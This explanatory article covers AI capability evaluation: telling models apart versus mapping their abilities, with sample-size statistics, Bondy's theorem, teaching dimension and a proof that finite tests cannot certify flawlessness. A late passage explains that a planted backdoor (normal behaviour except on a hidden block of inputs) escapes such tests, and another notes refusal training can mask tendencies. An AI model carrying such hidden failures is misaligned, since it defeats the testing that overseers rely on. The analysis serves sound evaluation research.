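# Telling AI models apart or mapping their capabilities in full: the aims of capability evaluation and the number of test items each needs

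## What a capability evaluation can aim to establish

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can and cannot do. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, marks the answers, and uses the marks to draw a conclusion about a capability, such as mathematical reasoning, legal reasoning or deception. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several purposes, including quantifying what a system can do, tracking progress, comparing many systems and estimating risks. These purposes need very different amounts of testing. A handful of questions may be enough to show that two models differ, but finding out everything that either model can do may take more questions than anyone could ask.

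A few terms come first. An *item* is one question or task, which a model gets right (1) or wrong (0). The *test size* is the number of items that a model faces. The *domain* is the whole set of tasks about which the evaluator wants to make a claim, and the test items are usually a small part of it. A *benchmark* is a standard set of items that evaluators give to many models, and a model's *score* is the number or share of items it gets right. A *response matrix* is a table of the results, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Here is a small invented one:

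| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose for now that these six items are the whole domain, and that a model always gives the same answer to the same item.

A and B have equal scores and different abilities. If item 3 is a geometry proof and item 5 is a translation from Polish, then A can do the proof and B can do the translation, so B is the better choice for anyone with Polish documents to translate. The score of 4 hides this because adding up the marks discards which items they came from. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature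 because they understand how heat expands mercury. For most AI benchmarks, nobody has a comparable account of what produces the score. Evaluators usually average each row of the matrix and rank the models, which leaves most of the information in the matrix unused. One matrix that Truong and Koyejo work with, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. Ranking by average reduces its roughly 93 million marks to 4,416 numbers.

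### Separating models and mapping them

If the evaluator only wants to tell the four models apart, items 3 and 5 are enough, and the other four can be skipped. A gets only item 3 right, B gets only item 5 right, C gets both right and D gets both wrong, so each model has a different pattern of answers. The two-item scores (2 for C, 1 each for A and B, 0 for D) also put the models in the same order as the six-item scores, including the tie between A and B.

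But a model's results on items 3 and 5 don't show how it would do on the other four. Those two items worked well on these models because somebody chose them after running all six items on all four models. Suppose a fifth model, E, which nobody has tested before, fails items 3 and 5, as D does. Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers on the six items, 16 remain, with total scores from 0 to 4. E might be as good as A overall, or it might get nothing right. The short test can even reverse the true order of two models. A model that passes only items 3 and 5 gets full marks on the short test and 2 out of 6 on the long one, while a model that passes only the other four items gets zero and 4 out of 6.

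*Separating models*, also called discrimination, means establishing that two models differ, or which of them is better. *Full characterisation*, or an *exact map*, means knowing a model's result on every item in the domain. An exact map of an unknown model requires testing every item if no link between items is assumed. An *approximate map* gives the model's success rate on each of many tasks to within a stated error, but not its result on every item.

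According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, an evaluation would ideally describe a system's behaviour on all possible inputs, but in practice most approaches report a summary. The most common summary is an average. Some evaluators instead report an extreme, such as the worst failure or the best performance they could obtain. Others fit a function, such as success rate against task difficulty, which comes closest to a full map because it can be used to predict results on untested items.

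*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that testing every possible input is infeasible, so benchmarks use a set of examples that evaluators hope is representative. It adds that performance can drop sharply when inputs change only slightly. This makes it harder to map a model's capabilities in full, because if a reworded question can get a different answer, it counts as a separate item, and the domain is far larger than the list of topics suggests.

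The word "discrimination" can be confusing here because psychometrics, the science of mental testing, uses it differently. *Item discrimination* is how sharply a single item divides stronger models from weaker ones. It is a parameter in item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the example, item 4 has the highest item discrimination. The models that pass it average 4.3 items right and the one that fails it has 2, a gap of 2.3, whereas for item 3 the averages are 4.5 and 3, a gap of 1.5. Yet no pair of items that includes item 4 separates all four models. For instance, items 3 and 4 don't distinguish A from C, and items 4 and 5 don't distinguish B from C. An evaluator who picks the items with the highest individual discrimination can end up with several that divide the models at the same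 place.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced testing

Educational psychologists made much the same distinction in the 1960s. A *norm-referenced* interpretation of a test score compares a person with other people, while a *criterion-referenced* interpretation describes what the person can do. Robert Glaser introduced the second term in a 1963 article, and James Popham and Husek published an influential follow-up in 1969. Popham recounted this history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014).

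During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees in the usual way, by comparing each one with earlier trainees. That suits a military with few places and many applicants. After the war, Glaser worked on programmed instruction, whose designers kept revising a course until nearly everyone learned the material. Nearly everyone then scored close to the top, so comparisons between students were no longer informative, even though the instruction had succeeded. Similarly, a benchmark on which every leading model scores 97% can no longer separate those models, but it is still good evidence that all of them can do the tasks.

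Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test that contains a representative sample of the 250 hard words a class has studied. On the criterion-referenced reading, a student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has mastered about 90% of the 250 words. On the norm-referenced reading, the same student might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other students did. The percentile is nearly useless to a teacher deciding whether to move on to the next list. But the criterion-referenced reading is still not an exact map, since it doesn't show which 25 or so words the student would get wrong.

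Popham insists in the ASCD article that the labels "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" apply to interpretations of results, not to tests. A district can build a test to find out whether pupils have three mathematical skills, then use the same test to report percentiles once it has a few years of results. The intended use still affects which items a test-builder keeps. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that spread between test-takers, which norm-referenced testing depends on, is irrelevant to criterion-referenced testing. In the four-model example, items 1 and 2 (which every model passes) and item 6 (which every model fails) do not separate the models, so a test-builder who wants a ranking should drop all three. Dropping them would remove half the domain for someone who wants to know what the models can do.

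AI evaluators have inherited problems from criterion-referenced testing. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, traced one of them to Glaser's original article, which uses "criterion" to mean both an absolute standard of performance and a specified set of behaviours. Popham favours defining a criterion as a domain of skill or knowledge, because a teacher cannot work out what to teach from a pass mark alone. Narrow domains become too numerous for a teacher to keep track of, while a broad one such as "can read increasingly complex texts" is too vague to act on. The claim that an AI model "can reason" is too vague in the same way. Livingston also listed four basic questions that researchers were still trying to answer after ten years of work, including how many items a criterion-referenced test needs.

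The case for criterion-referencing is arguably stronger for AI models than for schoolchildren, because the comparison group changes so fast. C is the best of the four models in the table, but if two better models were added, it would rank third with all six of its answers unchanged. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a "very volatile" reference point for this reason, and builds instead on scales that rate each item by the cognitive demands it makes, such as quantitative reasoning or attention. It then adds a comparison with people, which is also norm-referenced but uses a more stable norm group.

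### Error from testing a sample

So far we have treated the six items as the whole domain, so C's lead over A is certain. Usually the items are a sample from a larger set of tasks, and the evaluator cares about performance on that larger set. AI 800-3, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider universe is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

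The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary from one random draw of items to another. For a model whose true success rate is p, tested on n items drawn independently at random, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. If the six items were a random sample, A's score of 67% would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points, which is larger than the one-item gap of about 17 points between A and C.

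The *confidence level* is how often a method produces an interval that contains the true value. With a reasonably large sample, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new items and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate, though any single one might not. For example, a score of 86% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.1 points, which gives an interval from about 83.8% to 88.2%.

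*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Truong and Koyejo give the example of one model at 86% and another at 84%, and ask how much of such a gap is noise. Suppose those are the true success rates, and each model answers its own random sample of 1,000 items. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of 1.6 points. A conventional test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when two models are equal, would detect the gap only about 24% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 5,000 items per model. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, because the test would probably have missed a modest difference.

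These formulas treat items as interchangeable, but real items differ in difficulty. NIST analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks with a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty, and found that this often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. This method cannot correct for a sample that misrepresents the domain. If a benchmark contains only easy translation, adding similar items will reduce the standard error without showing how well a model handles harder translation.

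### Who wants which aim

A developer choosing between two versions of a model wants to tell them apart, and a researcher tracking progress from one generation to the next mostly wants the same. Most published work serves these people. Burden and colleagues sort the papers they review into six paradigms, and benchmarking, whose typical motive is comparison, accounts for 57%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists among the practical advantages of automated tests that they scale to large numbers of results and treat different models consistently. Carro and colleagues point out that researchers who want to improve a model need more than a ranking, because they have to learn when and why the model fails.

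A user with one task needs to know how well a model does that task, not how it ranks or everything it can do. A firm that wants to automate its invoices, for example, needs to know a model's success rate on invoices like its own and whether that rate is good enough for the job. Even the best model on a general leaderboard may fall short, while the fifth-best may be good enough and cheaper. NIST says in AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, that sound evaluations can inform procurement, but that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

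Regulators and safety teams ask whether a model has a particular ability at all. Burden and colleagues observe that they and commercial adopters both use the phrase "capability evaluations", though regulators want to know if a system is safe to deploy and adopters want to know if it can do a job. Ranking models is a poor way to answer the regulators' question. If item 1 in the table were a dangerous task, all four models could do it, but the two-item test that separates them would leave it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a fundamental disconnect between what existing benchmarks measure and what the EU AI Act requires. The code of practice under that law names specific capabilities of concern, including the ability to advance AI research autonomously, and a high average score on general questions does not show whether a model has them.

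One clear success on a task too hard to pass by luck shows that the model can do it. A run of failures shows much less, since the evaluator may have tried the wrong items or asked in the wrong way. *Bench-2-CoP* warns that training a model to refuse harmful requests can hide tendencies that more sophisticated prompting would bring out. Burden and colleagues likewise argue that, in safety testing in general, failing to find a flaw does not show that the system is safe to deploy.

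## How many items an exact map needs

The number of items an exact map needs depends on how many models the evaluator can rule out before testing. A handful of items will identify a model known to be one of a few candidates, but if the model could be anything, the evaluator has to test every item in the domain. This assumes for now, as with the four-model table, that a model always gives the same answer to the same item.

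### Telling known models apart

Suppose an evaluator has complete results for N models, no two alike, and then receives one of them without its name. If each item has two possible results, k items have 2ᵏ possible patterns of results. When 2ᵏ is smaller than N, at least two models share a pattern, and the evaluator cannot tell which of them it has. So in the worst case k must be at least log₂ N. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), a survey of this kind of problem, gives the bound for evaluators who choose each item after seeing the previous answers. Letting the evaluator choose items at random and be wrong a quarter of the time lowers the bound by only one item.

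For 100 models, log₂ N is about 6.6, so the evaluator needs at least 7 items. Seven are enough only if the items split the models very evenly. Otherwise the evaluator needs more, but never more than N − 1, or 99 here, because some fixed set of N − 1 items always separates all N models. This is Bondy's theorem, published in 1972.

If every two of N models differ on some item, at most N − 1 items are needed to tell them all apart. The models start in one group. While any group has two or more models, some item distinguishes two of them, and running it splits the group. Each new item adds at least one group, and there can be at most N groups, so N − 1 items are enough. A hundred known models therefore take between 7 and 99 items, even if the domain contains millions.

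For the 4,416 models in Truong and Koyejo's leaderboard matrix, the range is 13 to 4,415 questions, provided that no two rows are identical.

Some groups of N models need N − 1 items to tell them apart. Suppose there are 99 items and 100 models, where one model gets everything right and each of the others fails a different single item. If the evaluator leaves out any item, the model that fails it can't be distinguished from the one that gets everything right. *Characterizing extremal digraphs for identifying codes and extremal cases of Bondy's theorem* (2010) studies families of this sort, for which the theorem's bound of N − 1 cannot be lowered.

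Finding the smallest set of items is itself a hard computing problem. When items are chosen one at a time, the usual shortcut is to pick the item that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. Bshouty reports that, for N models, this takes at most ln N times as many items as the best possible strategy, or at most 4.6 times as many for 100 models.

All of this assumes the mystery model is on the list. If it isn't, a match on 7 items reveals as little about the rest of the domain as the two-item test did about model E.

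### When any pattern of answers is possible

A newly trained model is not on any existing list of candidates. If any pattern of right and wrong answers over M items is possible, there are 2ᴹ candidates, and the evaluator has to run all log₂ 2ᴹ = M items to identify the right one. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) explains that as long as one item is missing, at least two candidates agree on every item run so far.

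An exact map is therefore a special case of separating models, in which the models to be told apart are all possible models. Likewise, showing that two new models are identical requires giving all M items to both, although a single item can show that they differ if the evaluator finds the right one.

Whether an evaluator can test all M items depends on the domain. Adding two whole numbers between 0 and 999 gives a million problems (counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately), and a model that answers ten a second would finish them in about 28 hours. For whole numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10²⁰ problems, which would take about three million years at a million answers a second. So an evaluator can map addition exactly for numbers of up to three digits, but can't test every problem covered by the ordinary claim that a model "can add".

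### Confirming that a model is flawless

Evaluators often start from a claim, for example a developer's statement that a model gets every item right, and only have to check it. Checking a claim is sometimes easier than mapping the model's capabilities from scratch.

Goldman and Kearns (1992) introduced the relevant measure, the *teaching dimension*, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. They imagined a helpful teacher who knows the answer and picks examples to show a learner. In testing, the class is the list of models the evaluator considers possible. A *teaching set* for a model is a set of items that singles it out, because no other model in the class gives the same answers to all of them. The model's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is the largest of any model in it.

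In the worst case, mapping an unknown model takes at least as many items as the teaching dimension of its class. Bshouty explains that this is because the items an evaluator uses to identify a model must be enough to distinguish it from every other model in the class.

Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,001 possible models. One model is flawless, and each of the others fails a single item, different for each model. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) uses this class as an example. Confirming a faulty model takes one item, the one it fails, because no other model fails it. Confirming the flawless model takes all 1,000, because after 999 right answers the model could still be the one that fails the last item. Yet one item is enough to tell any two given models apart. In this setting, a developer's claim that a model has a specific fault is much easier to check than a claim that it has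 none.

The number falls sharply if the teacher and learner agree on a default. In *preference-based teaching*, the learner ranks the candidates in advance and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. If the flawless model ranks first, the teacher can convey it with no examples. This rule is reasonable when both want the learner to reach the right answer, but an evaluator who used it would be accepting the developer's claim that a model is flawless until an error appeared.

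If the domain is infinite, a model may have no finite teaching set. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a class of functions has a finite teaching dimension. Evaluators therefore have no general procedure for checking whether their assumptions make a finite test sufficient.

### What structure saves

An exact map needs fewer items if most patterns of results can be ruled out in advance. Suppose 1,000 items run from easiest to hardest, and a model that passes an item always passes every easier one. The number of items it passes then determines all its results, so there are 1,001 possible patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

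The evaluator can find that number by bisection, starting with item 500. If the model passes, the boundary lies at 500 or above, which leaves 501 possibilities. If it fails, 500 are left. The evaluator then asks the item in the middle of the remaining range and repeats the process. Ten questions are always enough, and by the counting bound, nine would not be. Checking a claimed boundary takes only two items, the hardest one that the model supposedly passes and the easiest one that it supposedly fails, so the teaching dimension is 2.

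The test can be shorter than 1,000 items only if each item is chosen based on the answers so far. A test fixed in advance would need all 1,000, because two models with neighbouring boundaries differ on only one item.

Few subjects form a single ladder, so Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced *knowledge space theory* in 1985 for testing students in subjects that don't. A *knowledge state* is the set of items that a student can do. The theory starts from a list of possible states, supplied by experts or data. The list is a *knowledge space* if it includes the state with no items and the state with all items, and if the combination of any two states on the list is also on the list.

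Take four items: single-digit addition, long addition, single-digit multiplication and long multiplication. Suppose nobody can do long addition or single-digit multiplication without single-digit addition, and nobody can do long multiplication without the other three. Of the 16 conceivable states, only six can occur:

- none of the items
- single-digit addition only
- both kinds of addition
- single-digit addition and single-digit multiplication
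- everything except long multiplication
- all four items

An examiner who starts with long addition can identify the state in three questions. With so few items this saves only one question, but the saving grows as the domain gets larger. If 1,000 items fall into ten unrelated subjects of 100 items each, and each subject is strictly ordered, bisecting takes 7 questions per subject, or 70 altogether.

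Pooling is another way to reduce the number of tests. Bshouty opens with Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal to find syphilis among American conscripts by mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. If at most one of 1,000 men is infected, one test shows whether there is a case, and ten more are enough to find it. The counterpart in AI evaluation is a long task that a model can complete only by getting every step right. One success would then clear all the steps together, which avoids the problem of the flawless model. But a model can make a mistake and correct it, or reach the right result by another route, so success on the whole task is weaker evidence than a negative blood test.

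### Why models break the ordering

These savings disappear if the assumed structure is wrong. Assuming prerequisites works reasonably well for schoolchildren, partly because schools teach long multiplication after single-digit multiplication. A language model did not learn in that order, and it may pass items people find hard while failing ones they find easy.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia questions at three levels of difficulty set by humans. Across all topics, the models' average accuracy followed the human ordering, at 60% on beginner questions, 52% on the middle level and 48% on expert questions. The researchers then took the six topics that models found easiest and the six they found hardest, and gave the same questions to five French speakers. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert, but on unfamiliar topics the models stayed close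 to random guessing at every level. The researchers suggest that difficulty for a model may depend on how much its training data contained about the topic. Five people make a small comparison group, but the result is a warning against using human difficulty ratings to order the questions for a bisection.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday questions that most people find easy and some leading models get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Several models fail it, even though AI has contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

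A model like that might pass items 500 to 1,000 and fail everything below. An evaluator using bisection asks item 500, then 750, then 875, and moves up after each pass. After ten right answers, the evaluator concludes that the model can pass all 1,000 items, although it fails 499 of them. Adaptive tests that allow for noisy answers can correct for an occasional slip, but this is a whole block of failures among supposedly easy items. To catch it, the evaluator has to test some items that the ordering implies the model will pass.

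### Failures that a test cannot find

Real models are finite programs, and programs of limited size can produce only a small fraction of all conceivable patterns of answers. This weaker kind of structure might be enough on its own to make a modest test sufficient.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that it doesn't in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They study rule-like capabilities, such as adding correctly or obeying a formal specification on every relevant input, where a few failures can disprove a claim to the capability. Their models are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that take n bits as input and output one. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is an item, and an output of 1 means that the model fails it. The evaluator can choose items in any way, including adaptively or at random, but sees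 only the circuit's outputs. The aim is to estimate the total number of failures to within M.

Their Theorem 3.10 concerns circuits whose permitted size is at least some constant times n, which is small. Suppose the evaluator makes at most T queries and

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

Then no testing method gets within M of the true number of failures with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit in the class.

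In their proof, Wu and colleagues choose the model at random. With probability one half, it is correct on every input. Otherwise, it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and is correct on the rest. Yao's minimax principle lets them consider only evaluators that make no random choices. If every such evaluator errs with at least a certain probability on the randomly chosen model, then any randomised evaluator errs with at least that probability on some particular model.

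Because a flawless model's answers are all the same, such an evaluator always asks it the same T items. The chance that a randomly placed block touches any of these items is at most about T × (2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which the condition limits to a quarter. So in at least about three cases out of four, the faulty model gives the same answers as the flawless one.

The evaluator must now name a number. A number of M or less is too low by more than M whenever the block exists, and a number greater than M is too high by more than M whenever the model is flawless. Either way, the evaluator is wrong at least about 3/8 of the time, which is more than the one third that the theorem allows.

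A small circuit can behave like this because it only has to test whether the input is at least one number and at most another. The number of gates needed for these two comparisons grows in proportion to n.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. With a tolerance of 1,000 failures, the hidden block has 2,001 items and the condition becomes T × 2,001 ≤ 262,144. This holds for T = 131, so 131 queries cannot determine the number of failures to within 1,000. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for sufficiently large n, but the counting already works at 20 bits. The faulty circuit can be described in 40 bits, as two 20-bit numbers marking the ends of the block, yet 131 queries are too few to determine whether it is there.

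Many benchmarks have more than 131 items, but that number is only a lower limit. For a model that fails about half of the time, a random sample would need around 526,000 items, half the domain, to estimate its total failures to within 1,000 with 95% confidence.

The limit also rises quickly with the size of the input. With 40-bit inputs and the same tolerance of 1,000 failures, 137 million queries are too few. If the tolerance is instead a fixed share of all inputs, the limit hardly changes with input size. At 0.1%, it stays at about 125 queries. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to count failures or rule them out, but much less of one for anyone who can accept a small failure rate.

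The theorem is about the worst case, in which a model fails on one tidy block of inputs. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a case, but deliberate tampering could. Somebody who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally except on a few chosen inputs, and Wu and colleagues note that their result is related to earlier work on the limits of backdoor detection. They prove the theorem only for circuits, but they expect similar results to hold for neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

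Knowing how failures are arranged can reduce the number of items needed. If the evaluator knew that any failures came in a single block of 2,001 consecutive inputs, testing every 2,001st input would be certain to find the block and would take only 524 items.

Wu and colleagues give a more striking exception, the *parity functions*. Each one outputs whether an odd number of the bits in a particular subset of the input are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if a model is known to compute some parity function, but computes the wrong one, each random item has an even chance of revealing the error, and the chance that ten items all fail to reveal it is 1 in 1,024.

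In this case, an evaluator can even get an exact map by giving the model an input in which only the first bit is 1, then one in which only the second is, and so on. Each answer shows whether that bit belongs to the chosen set. These twenty items determine the results on all 1,048,576 inputs, and the counting bound allows no fewer. The difficulty is that the evaluator must already know that the model computes a parity function, and that knowledge has to come from something other than the model's answers.

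### Settling for a low failure rate

Random sampling becomes much more useful if the evaluator gives up on exactness. Suppose a model fails a share p of the domain, and the evaluator draws n items independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run without failures rules out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. So after n items without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

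| Failure rate to rule out | Items without a failure, 95% confidence | Items without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each extra decimal place of reliability requires ten times as many items. The figures also assume that the model makes no errors. If it fails one item, the evaluator needs roughly 4,700 items instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

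The formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain or on how the model works. Wu and colleagues stress that guarantees of this kind depend entirely on how the evaluator draws the items, and they extend the idea to averages over many environments. The zero-failure bound is therefore a good complement to bisection. An evaluator who has used ten questions to place a model on a ladder of difficulty can draw 299 random items from all those the ladder predicts the model will pass. If the model gets all 299 right, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the ladder is wrong about fewer than 1% of the items it predicts the model will pass.

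The evaluator learns a bound on the failure rate, but not where the failures are. In the domain of 1,048,576 inputs, a failure rate just under 0.1% allows more than 1,000 failures, all of which could be in one block. A service that handles a million ordinary requests a day at that rate would make up to 1,000 mistakes a day, which may be tolerable for sorting photographs. But an attacker who knows where the block is can make the model fail every time. The bound doesn't cover the attacker's requests because they don't resemble the random draw.

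### When the same question gets different answers

Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so a model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. One right answer therefore doesn't show how reliably the model answers even that item.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures how much this matters on easy questions. The benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. They cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects and simple arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of right answers on a single try. A more lenient score gives credit if the model succeeds at least once in repeated attempts. The strictest score counts a family as passed only if the model gets every variant right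 across repeated attempts.

The best five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on the lenient measure. On the strict measure, which required consistency, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores dropped much more, and across all 18 models the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

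Part of the drop comes from requiring several successes in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt gets four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The 86% is therefore a measure of the same behaviour by a standard closer to what some users need, not evidence that these models are worse than their single-try scores suggested. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, makes the same point about automated work with many steps. At 97% per step, a job of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds if mistakes can't be corrected.

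The strict measure also spreads the models out. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient scores were all between 98.5% and 100%, while the strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues designed the test to measure a floor instead of ranking models at the top of their abilities, but it also ranks them rather well.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for everyday questions in general. Each original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure on it would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the questions harder for models than a random sample would be, so the zero-failure bound does not apply to the wider domain. Rojas reports that DeepMind is also withholding 432 of the 544 prompts to stop developers from training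 on them, so outsiders can inspect only 112.

If a model's answers vary randomly, an exact map requires repeated runs of each item, even for a short list. Each entry is then a probability of success, and the zero-failure formula applies to every item separately. Four correct answers in four runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure on that item is at most 53%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs of the same question without a failure. For all 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, that would be 162,656 runs per model.

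## Estimating performance on many tasks to a stated precision

Few users need an exact map. A law firm that wants to hand some of its work to a model has to know how often the model succeeds at tasks such as summarising contracts and translating letters, but it can tolerate an error of a few percentage points on each. An approximate map is a list of such success rates. The impossibility theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because it gives an average for each task instead of an exact count of failures.

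A model's success rate can differ widely from task to task. The 2020 model GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

To make an approximate map, the evaluator takes five steps:

1. Define each task, including which items belong to it and how to mark the answers.
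2. Choose the largest acceptable error and the confidence level.
3. Calculate how many items each task needs.
4. Draw that many items at random from each task and run the model on them.
5. Report a success rate and a confidence interval for every task.

The first step, defining each task, is harder than it looks. Wu and colleagues define a task as a probability distribution over items together with a rule for marking answers. "Translation" meets that definition only once both are specified, for example as translating letters picked at random from last year's post, with a bilingual lawyer marking the results. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, a testing procedure for language models, give "knowing a lot of facts" and "doing my job" as examples of tasks too vague to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should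 state what they have left out and measure the components of a broad ability separately.

### How many items one task needs

The number of items follows from the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with success rate p. If the confidence interval is to extend ε either side of the score, then z√(p(1 − p)/n) = ε, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

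n = z²p(1 − p)/ε².

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a model expected to get 80% of items right. To estimate its accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 246 items, because 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 245.9.

The evaluator doesn't know p before running the test. If the evaluator guesses 80% and the model gets 60%, 246 items give a margin of error of 6.1 points instead of 5. The safe choice is p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. This raises the number of items to 385, which is enough whatever the result.

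Cybenko and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α, the acceptable chance of a miss, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(2/α)/(2ε²).

For an error of 5 points and α = 0.05, this comes to 738 items. That is nearly twice the 385 from the formula with z, but the guarantee holds for any sample size and any scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit. The formula with z assumes the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true.

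A caption in *TEL'M* lists 738 as the number of test items needed for an error of 0.1. By the formula in the same paper, an error of 0.1 in each direction takes only 185 items. The 738 is right if 0.1 is the full width of the interval, from 5 percentage points below the score to 5 above. Mixing up the two conventions changes the sample size by a factor of four, so it helps to check which one a published figure follows.

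| Items needed at 95% confidence | Error of 10 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate 95% | 19 | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| Expected success rate 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| Worst case (50%) | 97 | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| Hoeffding | 185 | 738 | 4,612 | 18,445 |

The smallest numbers in the table are unreliable, because the bell curve is a poor approximation for 19 items.

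All these test sizes apply when the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance. If the evaluator instead checks the interval after every item and stops when it looks narrow enough, the calculation is invalid unless the method allows for this, as the sequential bounds in Cer-Eval do.

An evaluator with a limited budget can also run the same items several times instead of finding new ones. Let B be the variance in the model's chance of success across items, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. With n items run r times each, the variance of the score is B/n + W/(nr). Repeats reduce only the W term, so they are useless if the model always answers an item the same way. If the model's chance of success is the same on every item, repeats are as good as new items.

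NIST found that real tasks differ in this respect even when scores are equal. A group of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin problems, the models answered each question more consistently, and their results differed more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of an estimate less on the penguin problems than on the fallacies.

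### Fifty-seven subjects at once

When each task is measured separately, the total number of items needed is the number per task times the number of tasks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to find models' blind spots across 57 subjects. Estimating accuracy in each subject to within 5 points takes 385 items per subject in the worst case, or 21,945 in total. MMLU has 15,908 items, and only 14,079 of those are in the test set.

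MMLU's test set has an average of 247 items per subject, almost exactly the number needed at this precision for a model that scores 80%. But the subjects differ in size, and the guaranteed minimum is 100 items, which gives a worst-case error of 9.8 points. A score of 26% on a subject that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 35%, so it does not show that the model is doing better than guessing. MMLU is therefore too small to measure every subject to this precision, although the average over the whole test set has an error of only about 0.8 points.

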